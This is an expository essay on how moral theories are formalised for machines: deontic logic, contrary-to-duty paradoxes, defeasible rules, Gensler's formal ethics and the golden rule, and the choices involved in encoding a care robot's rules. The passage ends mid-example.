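# Formalising moral theories and cases for machine ethics

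## Why moral theories are written for machines, and in what kinds of language

Machine ethics is the field of enabling machines to apply moral principles in their decisions. Some researchers call it artificial morality or computational ethics. It differs from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers. In *Preface for The Machine Ethics Workshop*, Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues trace the start of machine ethics within computer science to a symposium that the AI society AAAI held in autumn 2005.

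A year after that symposium, *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described the basic difficulty. Engineers are good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but nobody has a clear specification of moral behaviour. Moral philosophy is the natural place to look for one, but philosophers write for human readers, who use common sense to fill gaps in the text. A program has only what its programmers put into it. Somebody therefore has to formalise a moral theory by restating it in a language with a fixed vocabulary and fixed rules of inference or calculation.

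In May 2016 philosophers, computer scientists and roboticists met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss how to engineer moral agents. *Engineering Moral Machines*, the seminar report by Fisher, List and colleagues, divides the work into two challenges. Philosophers have to formalise ethics in a format that a machine can implement, and computer scientists and roboticists then have to implement it. The report illustrates the difficulty of the philosophers' task with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving painful electric shocks, and nobody can free him without interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Most readers have an intuition about whether the number of viewers matters, but a formalised theory needs an explicit answer, because the program must either count the viewers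 or ignore them.

The participants compared several formats. In a logic, the translator writes moral principles as formulas, and a program derives from them what an agent may do. In decision theory, the translator assigns a number to how well each option turns out for each affected person, and the moral question becomes a search for the option with the best total. Franz Dietrich and Christian List proposed a more general format, a function that takes the set of options open to an agent and returns the permissible ones. The function is determined by which properties of the options matter in a given context and how bundles of those properties are ranked. If the number of viewers is not among the properties that matter, the function returns "rescue Jones" however large the audience. Two theories can permit exactly the same options for different reasons, and the seminar left open whether a machine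 also needs the reasons.

Fisher and colleagues conceded that no complete formalisation of common-sense morality existed. One participant, Kai Spiekermann, doubted that this was fatal, since people manage to be moral agents without a complete code, agreeing about clear cases and arguing about the rest.

### Which machines need a formalised theory

Many machines affect people for good or ill without containing any ethics. The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, separated four kinds of agent:

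- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is enough.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. A cash machine hands out the right amount and checks the account first.
- An explicit ethical agent has general principles or rules and fits them to different situations, including situations where they conflict.
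- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Only the explicit agent requires formalisation. The watch needs no ethics. The designers of the cash machine did the moral thinking in advance and built in the result, so the machine counts banknotes correctly without a theory of honesty. Humans can manage with principles in ordinary language. An explicit agent has to apply a general principle to a case its designers never considered and reach a verdict (that an option is permitted, forbidden or required, or ranks above another), so it needs the principle in a form it can compute with.

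Moor made two concessions that weaken this argument a little. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that implicit and explicit agents may sometimes differ only in degree. Moor also thought that an explicit agent might get its ethical knowledge by training a neural network, in which case nobody writes a theory down. So formalisation is necessary for explicit agents whose principles people program, but perhaps not for others.

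### The theories and the ways of building them in

Consequentialism judges an action by its outcomes. In its best-known form, utilitarianism, the right action is the one that produces the most overall well-being.

In deontology, the morality of an action depends on whether it conforms to moral rules or duties, such as a duty not to deceive. In Kant's version, the agent's intention matters, and a good result does not make up for a bad intention.

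Virtue ethics starts from character. In this theory, an action is good if it shows virtues such as courage or benevolence, or if a person with those virtues would do it.

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) applies consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics to the same scene, in which teenagers harass an elderly man on the subway and a woman comes to his aid. A consequentialist approves because the man's relief outweighs the teenagers' lost amusement, a deontologist because there is a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist because the woman showed benevolence and courage. In another of the paper's examples, the theories give different verdicts. John tries to deceive Sally about the shortest way to work but is misinformed and accidentally tells her the truth. A Kantian condemns John, although the outcome is good. The choice of theory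 therefore determines what every case description must contain. A program that implements Kant's theory needs data about what John intended, while a simple utilitarian program does not.

The same survey covers 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, and sorts them by ethical theory, by non-technical choices such as the method of evaluation, and by technology. It also has a category for particularism, the view that no general principle fits all situations. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the theories and still disagreed on four papers after several rounds, so it is not always obvious which theory a program embodies. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) is instead organised by the steps of a decision: the source of the ethical guidance, the method that turns it into a decision, and the evaluation of the result. Its table of sources lists seven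 works under act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its effect on well-being, and one under rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules in the same way. The table also lists traffic laws, the rules of the air and the laws of war, so the "theory" in a machine is often a professional code.

How the ethics gets into the machine is a separate matter from which ethics it is. The usual division comes from Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial morality* (2005). In top-down design, people state the principles and program the machine to follow them. In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or experience, and hybrid design combines the two. (Tolmeijer and colleagues also use "hybrid" for a machine that mixes theories, for instance one that follows duties and turns to utility when the duties conflict.)

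Fisher and colleagues point out that a training approach needs no complete theory, only enough examples labelled with the right judgements, but that people disagree about which judgements are right and the trained system may be unable to explain its choices. A top-down system is predictable, and its builders can in principle prove that its reasoning works as they intended. But according to Tolmeijer and colleagues, somebody must interpret loosely stated human knowledge before a machine can use it, and may lose or misrepresent part of it.

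### One rule in five languages

There are several stopping places between a philosopher's paragraph and working software. An invented rule for a care robot can pass through all of them. It starts as prose:

> A care robot must not wake a sleeping patient unless a dose is urgent.

A nurse could act on this sentence. Its author had to decide only that sleep deserves protection and that medicine can outweigh it. The sentence does not specify whose dose counts, or whether an urgent dose permits or requires the robot to wake the patient.

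Structured prose puts the same content under fixed headings:

By default, the robot does not wake a sleeping patient. The exception is when a dose of that patient's own medicine is urgent, in which case the robot wakes the patient.

Whoever fills in the last line has to choose between permission and duty, and here the author chose duty. If the author had chosen permission, a robot that let someone sleep through an urgent dose of heart medicine would have broken no rule.

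The next version uses keywords. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, write robot rules in a domain-specific language, a small artificial language for one kind of task. In approximately their notation the rule becomes:

```
when DoseDue and patientAsleep
  then not WakePatient within 30 minutes
  unless doseUrgent then WakePatient within 5 minutes
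```

Capitalised words are events and the others are measures, which the robot reads from its sensors or records. The "unless" clause is a defeater, a condition that cancels or replaces the rule's requirement. The author had to choose an event that triggers the rule, two time limits, and measures that the robot can obtain. The choice of event narrowed the rule, because the prose version banned waking the patient at any hour and this one applies only when a dose falls due. A robot that wakes a patient at three in the morning to ask about breakfast does not violate it.

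Both of these versions are semi-formal. Their structure is fixed, but a term like "doseUrgent" still gets part of its meaning from ordinary English.

A logical formula needs a few symbols, which later sections use as well.

| Symbol | Read as | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A | not A | A is false |
| A ∧ B | A and B | both are true |
| A ∨ B | A or B | at least one is true, possibly both |
| A → B | if A then B | false only when A is true and B is false |
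| ∀x | for all x | what follows holds of everything |
| ∃x | there is an x | what follows holds of at least one thing |

With these, the rule takes two lines:

```
∀p ((Asleep(p) ∧ ¬∃d (DoseFor(d, p) ∧ Urgent(d))) → ¬Wake(p))
∀p ((Asleep(p) ∧ ∃d (DoseFor(d, p) ∧ Urgent(d))) → Wake(p))
```

The two lines mean that, for every patient p who is asleep, the robot does not wake p if there is no urgent dose for p, and wakes p if there is one. The second line is needed because logicians commonly read "unless" as "or", which turns the rule for a sleeping patient into "the robot does not wake the patient, or a dose is urgent". That is equivalent to the first line alone, so the robot may do nothing when a dose is urgent. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, found that the "or" reading causes further problems when one "unless" follows another, and they replaced the word with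 an explicit if-then-else.

The formula again bans the breakfast visit, but it no longer includes the time limits or the "must". The two lines describe a robot that complies, and they cannot express that a robot which failed to comply ought to have done otherwise. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, adds symbols for this. "Asleep" and "Urgent" are primitives, terms the formula uses without defining.

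A program cannot leave them undefined:

```
def decide(patient, now):
    if patient.sleep_score < 0.8:
        return "no restriction"
    for dose in patient.doses_not_given:
        if dose.latest_safe_time - now <= timedelta(minutes=30):
            return "wake"
    return "do not wake"
```

"Asleep" now means a score of at least 0.8 from a bed sensor, and "urgent" means that no more than thirty minutes remain in which the patient can safely take the dose. Both numbers are moral choices as well as technical ones, since a lower sleep threshold protects more light sleepers. The programmer also had to decide how often the program runs. If a dose is due at 3:00 and safe until 4:00, a program that runs every few minutes returns "do not wake" at first and "wake" from 3:30. The keyword rule triggers only at 3:00, when the dose is not yet urgent, so it never requires the robot to wake the patient.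 But after the latest safe time, the program calculates a negative number of minutes remaining, which is less than thirty, and returns "wake" for medicine that nobody should now give. No nurse would read the original sentence that way. The translator has to supply the background knowledge, both non-moral facts and common sense, without which a formalised rule gives wrong verdicts or none.

### Who still formalises in 2026

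The behaviour of most AI systems now in use comes from training and from guidelines that their developers write in ordinary prose. Vishwanath and Slavkovik, in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, describe the best-known training method for chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of alternative answers as the reward and doesn't require anyone to state a moral theory. Explicit formalisation continues as a small academic field, much of it concerned with robots that do a limited job. The third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR) took place in Manchester in November 2026. Its programme chair, Louise Dennis, told Scallan (2026), in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*, that she thought only five people had attended the first. An AAAI workshop on machine ethics in January drew 23 submissions, according to Yamakawa and colleagues.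 Care robots are a favourite application. Calinescu and colleagues use a home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments as their running example, and *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) sets nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Drones are another, and *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a case study by Ghosh and Smith that classifies a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and checks its behaviour automatically. A few researchers still formalise whole theories, as Olson (2026) does in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* with a logic for Kant's universal law. Some in the field doubt how far formalisation can go. *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026) raises the question of whether people can specify all ethical requirements in advance once AI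 systems interact in complex ways, which matters much more for a general-purpose assistant than for a robot with nine rules.

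## The logic of ought, and Gensler's formal ethics

Deontic logic supplies the "must" that the care robot's formula lacked. Ernst Mally published a first symbolic system in 1926, and the field took its modern shape after G. H. von Wright's papers of 1951. The most studied system, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), is standard deontic logic. It adds a single operator, O, to ordinary logic. If p is "the robot wakes the patient", then Op means "it is obligatory that the robot wakes the patient". The other statuses are abbreviations:

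| Status of p | Symbol | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Op | primitive |
| Permissible | Pp | ¬O¬p |
| Forbidden | Fp | O¬p |
| Omissible | none | ¬Op |
| Optional | none | ¬Op ∧ ¬O¬p |

Permission would serve equally well as the starting point, with Op as short for ¬P¬p.

The position of "not" changes the meaning of an ought statement. ¬Op means that the robot has no duty to wake the patient, while O¬p means that it has a duty not to. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, shows how easily a translator can confuse the two. Article 20 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to take corrective action if the system does not conform to the rules. Lawniczak wrote that a provider whose system does conform "must not" take corrective action, but conceded in a footnote that "need not" might be better. Under "must not", a provider would break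 a rule by making further corrections to a conforming system.

Standard deontic logic has two characteristic axioms:

```
K    O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
D    Op → ¬O¬p
```

Under K, if it ought to be that p implies q, and p ought to be, then q ought to be. Under D, nothing can be both obligatory and forbidden. The system also includes all of propositional logic and a rule that whatever is provable is obligatory. That rule has the odd result that the robot has a duty to wake the patient or not wake the patient, but logicians keep it mainly for technical convenience.

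Logicians usually interpret these symbols using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A world is acceptable, or ideal, if everything obligatory happens in it. Op is true if p holds in every acceptable world, Pp if p holds in at least one, and Fp if p holds in none. Suppose there are three acceptable worlds and the robot wakes the patient in only one of them. Then Op and O¬p are both false, so waking the patient is optional. D follows from the requirement that there is always at least one acceptable world, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, they would both have to be true in that world.

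A state of affairs is obligatory if it holds in every acceptable world, so anything that follows from it is obligatory too. Alf Ross found an awkward consequence of this principle in 1941. If someone ought to post a letter, they also ought to post it or burn it, because the letter is posted or burned in every world where it is posted. Some logicians answer that the conclusion is true but misleading, and others give up the principle. A programmer can accept the principle as long as the program checks each action against all the obligations together. A planner that treats each derived obligation as a separate task could go wrong, because burning the letter would complete one of them.

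A related puzzle shows that the facts of a case belong outside the ought operator, O. If O applies to "Jones helps Smith and Smith has been robbed", it follows that Smith ought to have been robbed.

### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

Machines need rules for what to do after something has gone wrong. Logicians call a duty of this kind a contrary-to-duty obligation, and in 1963 Roderick Chisholm showed that standard deontic logic cannot represent it properly. These are Chisholm's four sentences with their most natural translation:

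```
1  Og          Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2  O(g → t)    It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3  ¬g → O¬t    If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4  ¬g          He does not go.
```

In English the sentences are consistent and describe an ordinary situation. In the logic they lead to a contradiction in four steps:

```
5  Og → Ot     from 2, by K
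6  Ot          from 1 and 5
7  O¬t         from 3 and 4
8  ¬O¬t        from 6, by D
```

Lines 7 and 8 cannot both be true.

The contradiction may come from the translation, which puts O outside the bracket in line 2 but inside the conditional in line 3. Giving both conditionals the same form removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from line 1 alone. Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional that starts "if he does not go" is true there because its condition is false. O(¬g → t) follows for the same reason, so the formula gives Jones no guidance if he stays at home. If line 2 becomes g → Ot instead, it follows from line 4, but nobody would infer from "Jones does not go" that he ought to tell his neighbours if he goes.

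Dropping axiom D does not help much either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that in such systems a single conflict of duties makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Its example is a promise to help a friend on Friday, with a duty to apologise on Saturday if the promise is broken. Even without D, it follows that one ought to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

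The usual repair is a conditional, or dyadic, operator. O(q | p) means "given p, it is obligatory that q", and logicians treat it as one unit that does not contain a separate "Oq". To evaluate it, they rank the worlds from better to worse. O(q | p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. For Jones a suitable ranking would be:

1. He goes and tells them.
2. He goes without telling them.
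3. He stays at home and tells them nothing.
4. He stays at home and tells them he is coming.

In the best world, Jones goes, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so O(t | g) is true. In the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't tell them, so O(¬t | ¬g) is true. He in fact stays at home, and no contradiction follows. The sentences are also independent. For instance, swapping the bottom two worlds makes O(¬t | ¬g) false and leaves the other three true.

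The repair leaves open what Jones ought to do now. His staying at home does not by itself turn O(¬t | ¬g) into a plain duty to say nothing, and in the best world overall he still tells them he is coming. Some logicians accept this, arguing that people do not escape a duty by intending to break it. Others want the fact that he stays at home to trigger the duty, but an example James Forrester gave in 1984 makes that hard to accept without limits. In it, if Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If the fact that he will kill her triggered that duty, Doe would now be obliged to kill her gently, although he could still refrain from killing her.

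The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common compromise, in which a fact triggers the duty only once it is settled, meaning nobody can change it any more. When the last bus has left without Jones, only the two worlds where he stays at home remain open, and in the better one he tells his neighbours nothing. José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a system that derives two kinds of duty. In the promise example, one ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but one actually ought to apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" means the same in both cases and that the duties merely hold at different times. It adds that it is unclear which of the two should guide action. If a robot logged when each option closed, one could work out from the log which duty was in force at a given time.

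Lawniczak nevertheless used Carmo and Jones's logic for several contrary-to-duty rules in the AI Act, including Article 20, and automated tools reasoned with them correctly.

### Rules with exceptions, and duties that belong to someone

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. With everyday rules, a new fact can remove one. From "do not wake a sleeping patient" and "this patient is asleep", a nurse concludes that waking the patient is wrong, then drops that conclusion on learning that a dose is urgent. The formula for the care robot avoided this problem by writing the exception into the condition. But the robot then has to establish that no dose is urgent before it can conclude anything, and somebody has to rewrite the rule for every new exception.

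A defeasible rule holds unless something defeats it. The translator writes the rules separately and adds a priority:

```
r1   Asleep      ⇒  O¬Wake
r2   UrgentDose  ⇒  O Wake
     r2 > r1
```

If the program's only input is that the patient is asleep, it applies r1. When the input also includes an urgent dose, both rules apply, r2 overrides r1, and the program withdraws its earlier conclusion. Adding a third rule for a fire alarm would not change the first two.

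W. D. Ross distinguished a prima facie duty, which counts in favour of an act, from the final duty that remains when everything has been considered. If a parent has promised to meet someone for lunch and then has to rush a choking child to hospital, the duty to the child overrides the promise. Standard deontic logic fits only the final duty, because its axiom D rules out conflicts between duties.

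Sometimes two duties conflict and neither overrides the other. Suppose I have promised Jones that I will meet him now and promised Smith that I won't. I also ought to visit Tom, and to give him a letter if I visit. It should follow that I ought to give Tom the letter, since this has nothing to do with the conflict. But several logics that tolerate conflicts can't derive this duty, because they give up the general principle needed to do so. Adaptive logics suspend the principle only for the duties that actually conflict, so they can still derive the duty to give Tom the letter.

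Another gap concerns who has the duty. "It ought to be that the patient is not woken" does not name anybody. Logics of agency add an operator, here E, for "the robot brings it about that". With w for "the patient is awake", three instructions come apart:

- ¬O E w: the robot has no duty to wake the patient.
- O¬E w: the robot has a duty not to wake the patient itself.
- O E¬w: the robot has a duty to make sure that the patient stays asleep, which may mean stopping a noisy visitor.

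These formulas assume that what an agent ought to do is whatever it ought to be the case that the agent does. John Horty attacked this assumption with a gambling example. An agent with $5 can keep it or bet it, and a bet may win another $5 or lose everything. If more money is better, the agent bets and wins in the best world, so the agent ought to bet, even though nothing is known about the odds. The problem is that an agent can choose an action but not which of its possible outcomes will occur.

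Agency has also proved hard to automate. Under Article 36 of the AI Act, if a body that certifies AI systems stops meeting its requirements, a separate notifying authority must restrict or withdraw that body's status. Lawniczak encoded a logic with both time and agency, but the software could not find a model to confirm that the encoding was consistent, presumably because all the encoding's models are infinite. A simpler extension of Carmo and Jones's logic allowed duties for flexible groups of agents but did not handle contrary-to-duty rules well.

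### Gensler's axioms and the golden rule

The logics so far concern what follows from an "ought". Harry Gensler, an American Jesuit philosopher, used similar tools to build a small ethical theory, first in a 1990 logic textbook and more fully in *Formal Ethics* (1996). The book limits the theory to formal principles, which contain only variables, logical terms and a few constants such as "ought", "believe" and "desire". A material principle, by contrast, mentions something concrete.

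"Do not kill" is a material principle, because "kill" names a particular kind of act. Replacing "kill" with a variable gives "do not do A", which nobody would accept for every A. But "do not combine believing that you ought not to do A with doing A" is plausible for any A. Formal ethics therefore does not forbid killing, but it does imply that anyone who believes killing is wrong and kills anyway is inconsistent.

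Kurumahmut (2025), in *Harry J. Gensler'in "Formal Ethics" Adlı Eserinin Türkçeye Çevirisi, Tahkiki*, translated the whole book into Turkish, including the chapter on its notation. Gensler underlines a letter to turn a statement into an imperative. With an exclamation mark in place of the underline, S means "you smile" and S! means "smile". The notation separates two forms that are easy to confuse:

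```
A → ¬B!       If you are doing A, do not do B.
¬(A! ∧ B!)    Do not combine doing A with doing B.
```

Gensler gives the example of a cyclist who should not accelerate and brake at once. The cyclist is accelerating, but it does not follow that the cyclist should not brake. The cyclist may need to stop, and should then brake and stop accelerating. Because imperatives are neither true nor false, Gensler calls an argument valid if its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. Gensler rejects a rival definition, that an argument is valid if obeying the premises guarantees obeying the conclusion, because it would make the argument about the cyclist valid.

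The system has four axioms of its own. In slightly simplified symbols they are:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptivity | Practise what you preach | OA! → A! |
| Universalizability | Judge similar cases alike | PA! → ∃F (FA ∧ ∀X (FX → PX!)) |
| Rationality | Be consistent | ¬(you accept A ∧ you accept B)!, where A and B are inconsistent |
| Ends-means | To achieve an end, take the necessary means | N(¬M → ¬E) → (E! → M!) |

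N means "it is causally necessary that". The formula for universalizability means that if an act is permissible, it has some property F such that every act with F is permissible in any real or imaginary case. F must be a universal property, which is one that involves no evaluation, proper names or pointer words such as "I" or "my", so "is done by me" does not qualify, though "is a theft" may.

The golden rule, "treat others as you want to be treated", follows from these axioms in three steps. Suppose Ann reads her flatmate Ben's letters.

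1. Prescriptivity applies to omissions too, so O¬A! → ¬A!. Reversed, this becomes A! → ¬O¬A!, which is the same as A! → PA!. If Ann acts deliberately, consistency requires her to accept that reading the letters is permissible.
2. By universalizability, some universal property makes it permissible. Now imagine the same situation with the roles reversed, so that Ben reads Ann's letters. Universal properties contain no names, so the imagined act has all the same ones. Ann has to accept that it would be permissible as well.
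3. Someone who accepts that an act is permissible must, to be consistent, be willing for it to happen. (This is the counterpart of prescriptivity for permissions.) Ann therefore has to be willing for Ben to read her letters in the reversed situation.

The result is a "do not combine" rule. Ann must not combine reading Ben's letters with being unwilling to have her own letters read in the same situation.

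The clause about the same situation blocks a familiar misuse. Someone who enjoys loud music at midnight cannot justify playing it by saying "I wouldn't mind", because the neighbour may have to get up at five, and that is part of the situation. In the version that The Catholic Register quotes from a later book, the test is also whether a person is willing now to be treated the same way in that situation. A judge who sends a burglar to prison would no doubt object if the roles were reversed, but the judge meets this test by being willing, while sitting in court, to be imprisoned if guilty of the same burglary.

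The form of the rule matters for the same reason. Under an if-then version, a judge who is unwilling to be imprisoned would have to release the burglar. The "do not combine" version leaves open whether the judge should change the sentence or the attitude.

### Can a formal system be neutral?

Gensler hoped that formal ethics could supplement almost any approach to ethics. In a review of Gensler's book, also titled *Formal Ethics*, Vorobej (1999) doubted that such a system can stay neutral about the content of morality and pointed to the lively criticism of universalizability.

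Gensler has a fairly good reply. The axiom does not specify which properties are morally relevant, and F can be a complete description of the act in universal terms. A utilitarian can include facts about well-being in F, and a Kantian can include facts about intentions. Even a particularist can accept that two cases alike in every universal respect deserve the same verdict.

But some moral views do not fit the system. An egoist who holds that everyone ought to serve his interests relies on a pointer word. A believer who holds that an act is wrong because it angers God relies on a proper name, unless "God" is short for a description such as "the creator of the universe". Prescriptivity is contestable too, since it implies that people who sincerely think "I ought to" but do not act are inconsistent, where others would see only weakness or indifference. Gensler prefers a Kantian reading of the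 system, which treats universalizability and rationality as synthetic, meaning that they are not true merely because of what the words mean, so a critic can deny them without misusing language. So Vorobej is right that the system has some moral content, although the main theories share that content.

That content is also thin, since a racist who is sincerely willing to be mistreated if he belonged to the other race passes the golden rule test. Gensler answers, in Kurumahmut's translation, that the rule filters out inconsistencies, and that bad information, imagination or desires will produce bad results. *The golden rule of ethics* contrasts this formal reading with a material one based on rational desire, and argues that the two can complement each other. In *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, Gensler rejects the idea that all of morality reduces to the rule.

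### What a programmer can use

Some of Gensler's axioms are easy for a machine to satisfy. A program that computes its verdict from a description of the case treats identical cases identically, as long as names and serial numbers are not among its inputs. To satisfy prescriptivity, the software must be designed so that the part that chooses actions never chooses one that the ethical part has ruled out.

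The "do not combine" form is less familiar. In a footnote, Gensler says that programs constantly use if-then commands but never "do not combine" commands, and wonders whether this marks an important difference between people and computers. This goes too far, because a database can reject a forbidden combination of entries. But somebody still has to program what happens next, and for Ann that would mean deciding whether she should put down the letters or change her mind about privacy.

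Deontic notation also exposes ambiguities that matter when several machines share a job. "Someone ought to answer the phone" can mean that it is obligatory that somebody answers, or that some particular person has a duty to answer. On a ward with two robots, the first reading is satisfied if either robot answers a call bell, but it does not assign the call to either. Similarly, it may be fine for either robot to be charging but disastrous for both to be charging at once.

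Some versions of deontic logic are closer to ordinary programming. In input/output logic, a norm is a pair consisting of a condition and a demand. The program feeds in the facts and gets obligations out, without treating norms as true or false, but it is unclear how to express a nested statement such as "it is permissible that this is obligatory". John-Jules Meyer's logic of actions instead marks states that involve a violation. An action is forbidden if carrying it out always leads to a marked state, and obligatory if omitting it always does. A programmer can implement this directly as a search through the states that a robot can reach.

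Software can check rules written in any of these systems for contradictions before a robot acts on them. In Lawniczak's experiments, a model finder confirmed that sets of encoded provisions were consistent, and a theorem prover checked sample judgements against them.

The logic does not supply the ranking of worlds, the priorities between rules or the list of violations. One programmer may rank letting a patient sleep and giving a dose an hour late above waking the patient to give it on time, and another may rank them the other way round. Both rankings satisfy every axiom of the dyadic logic, but robots programmed with them will treat the same patient differently.

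## Decisions that settle what a theory says before it is encoded

A moral theory has to supply the rankings and priorities that deontic logic leaves open, but philosophical texts rarely provide them in usable form. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) point out that a programmer can implement an ethical term only by restricting it to one interpretation. Choosing that interpretation is one of several decisions to make about the theory before writing the first formula.

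A case that Jason Millar devised shows how much depends on these decisions. Mia is an alcoholic who has a care robot because an injury prevents her from looking after herself. When she is already very drunk, she tells the robot to bring her another drink, which would harm her health. *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) applies four theories to the case. Two lead to refusing the drink, one leads to serving it, and one allows either.

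### Seven decisions, in order

Each decision depends on earlier ones. For example, a translator cannot define a theory's basic terms before knowing which claims contain them. But translators often go back a step after getting an absurd verdict.

1. **Choose a version of the theory.** In divine command theory, an act is right if God wills it, and believers disagree about what God has commanded. Rautenbach and Keet use the Ten Commandments, which do not mention drunkenness, so the robot may serve Mia. In a version for a church that also forbids drunkenness, it may not.

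2. **List the theory's claims.** The translator can encode every claim, merge several or leave some out. Rautenbach and Keet merged the first four commandments into one principle, that blasphemy is wrong. One of the four is the command to keep the sabbath. If the translator lists it separately, a robot may not do the laundry that day. If the program has only a general ban on blasphemy, it will probably find nothing wrong with laundry.

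3. **Fix the primitives.** "Happiness" could mean pleasure, satisfied preferences or good health. If it means getting what one asks for, another drink makes Mia happier, but if it means health, the drink makes her less happy. The translator can also leave the term undefined and have a person or another program supply its value in each case.

4. **Say who counts morally.** The options range from one person to all humans, animals or the whole of nature. Rautenbach and Keet discuss a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where it is illegal. If the family's interests come first, the home tells the parents, and if the whole public counts equally, it tells the police. The translator also has to decide whom the machine acts for. A home that acts for the whole family may report domestic violence, while one that acts for the violent husband may not.

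5. **Fix what is evaluated.** This can be an act, a rule, a maxim, a plan or a person's character. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use the example of a park that bans vehicles to protect people on foot. When someone in the park needs an ambulance, a program that evaluates the act lets it in. A program that asks only whether the ban is a good rule keeps it out.

6. **Fix the decision rule.** A theory may require the best option or accept any that is good enough, and it may add considerations up or give some of them a veto. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, imagine a program deciding whether to censor "Napalm Girl", a war photograph of a naked child. Allowing the photograph has two points in its favour, its historical importance and its place in the public domain, and one against, the child's nakedness. Censoring it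 has one point each way. If a permissible option needs at least two favourable points, only allowing the photograph is permissible. If any unfavourable point is a veto, neither option is.

7. **Say what happens when the theory is silent or its demands conflict.** Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, distinguish a permissive default, under which everything not forbidden is acceptable, from a restrictive one, under which only explicitly permitted or required actions are. If the robot has only the Ten Commandments, the permissive default leaves it free to serve Mia or refuse. Under the restrictive default neither option is acceptable, so the robot is as stuck as it would be in a conflict. For real conflicts, the translator can rank the principles, choose the least bad option or have the machine ask a human. Suppose a murderer asks a man where his mother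 is. A program that ranks killing as worse than lying would tell the man to lie. Rautenbach and Keet's model has no ranking, so it would report a conflict and give no verdict.

Technical convenience can influence all these decisions. Stenseke (2022), in *Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines*, warns of "computational simplification", in which researchers replace rich moral concepts with ones that are easy to compute. Duties are easy to write as the if-then commands of ordinary programming, and utility as a number for software to maximise. Stenseke thinks it is no coincidence that more than half of the systems in the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues used deontology, consequentialism or both.

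### Explication and adequate formalisation

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the name explication to the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one. One of his examples is the everyday concept of a fish, which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that Carnap called *piscis*, roughly "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes them. Carnap proposed four criteria for a good replacement:

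- Similarity: people can use the new concept instead of the old one where it matters, although some differences are allowed.
- Exactness: the rules for using the new concept are clearer.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept appears in many useful general statements, such as scientific laws.
- Simplicity: the definition and the laws are simple. This matters mainly when two candidates are otherwise about equally good.

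All four are matters of degree, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* stresses that there is no uniquely correct replacement. A programmer might, for instance, replace "harm" with "a fall of at least ten points in a health score". This definition is exact and simple, and it allows general rules about every action the robot can take. But humiliating a patient would no longer count as harm, so the definition is not very similar to the ordinary concept.

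P. F. Strawson objected that explication changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems result from imprecise language and disappear once the language is precise. Carnap's reply does not help much with Mia, because the robot still has to serve the drink or refuse it, however precisely anyone describes her situation.

Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, recommends stating a new concept's purpose and listing cases it has to get right before writing the definition and checking it. The purpose matters because a concept that suits one use can be bad for another. The botanical concept of a berry, which includes bananas and aubergines but not strawberries, suits botanists but would be a bad concept for a cook. If the list of cases for "harm" includes humiliation, the health score fails as a definition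 before anyone builds a robot that uses it. Brun requires a new concept to be unambiguous and consistent, but holds that most other requirements can be traded off against each other and that there is no mechanical way to do this.

Explication deals with single concepts, but a translator also has to turn whole sentences into formulas. Brun, in *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument*, discusses three kinds of criteria for this. The formula should be true in the same conditions as the sentence, it should correspond to the sentence's wording, and the translator should formalise similar sentences in similar ways. The requirement to be systematic can decide between formulas when the others do not. Brun's example is "every head of a horse is a head of an animal", with these among the candidates:

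```
A   ∀x (∃y (Horse(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)) → ∃y (Animal(y) ∧ HeadOf(x,y)))
B   ∀x ((Horse(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y,x)) → (Animal(x) ∧ ∃y HeadOf(y,x)))
```

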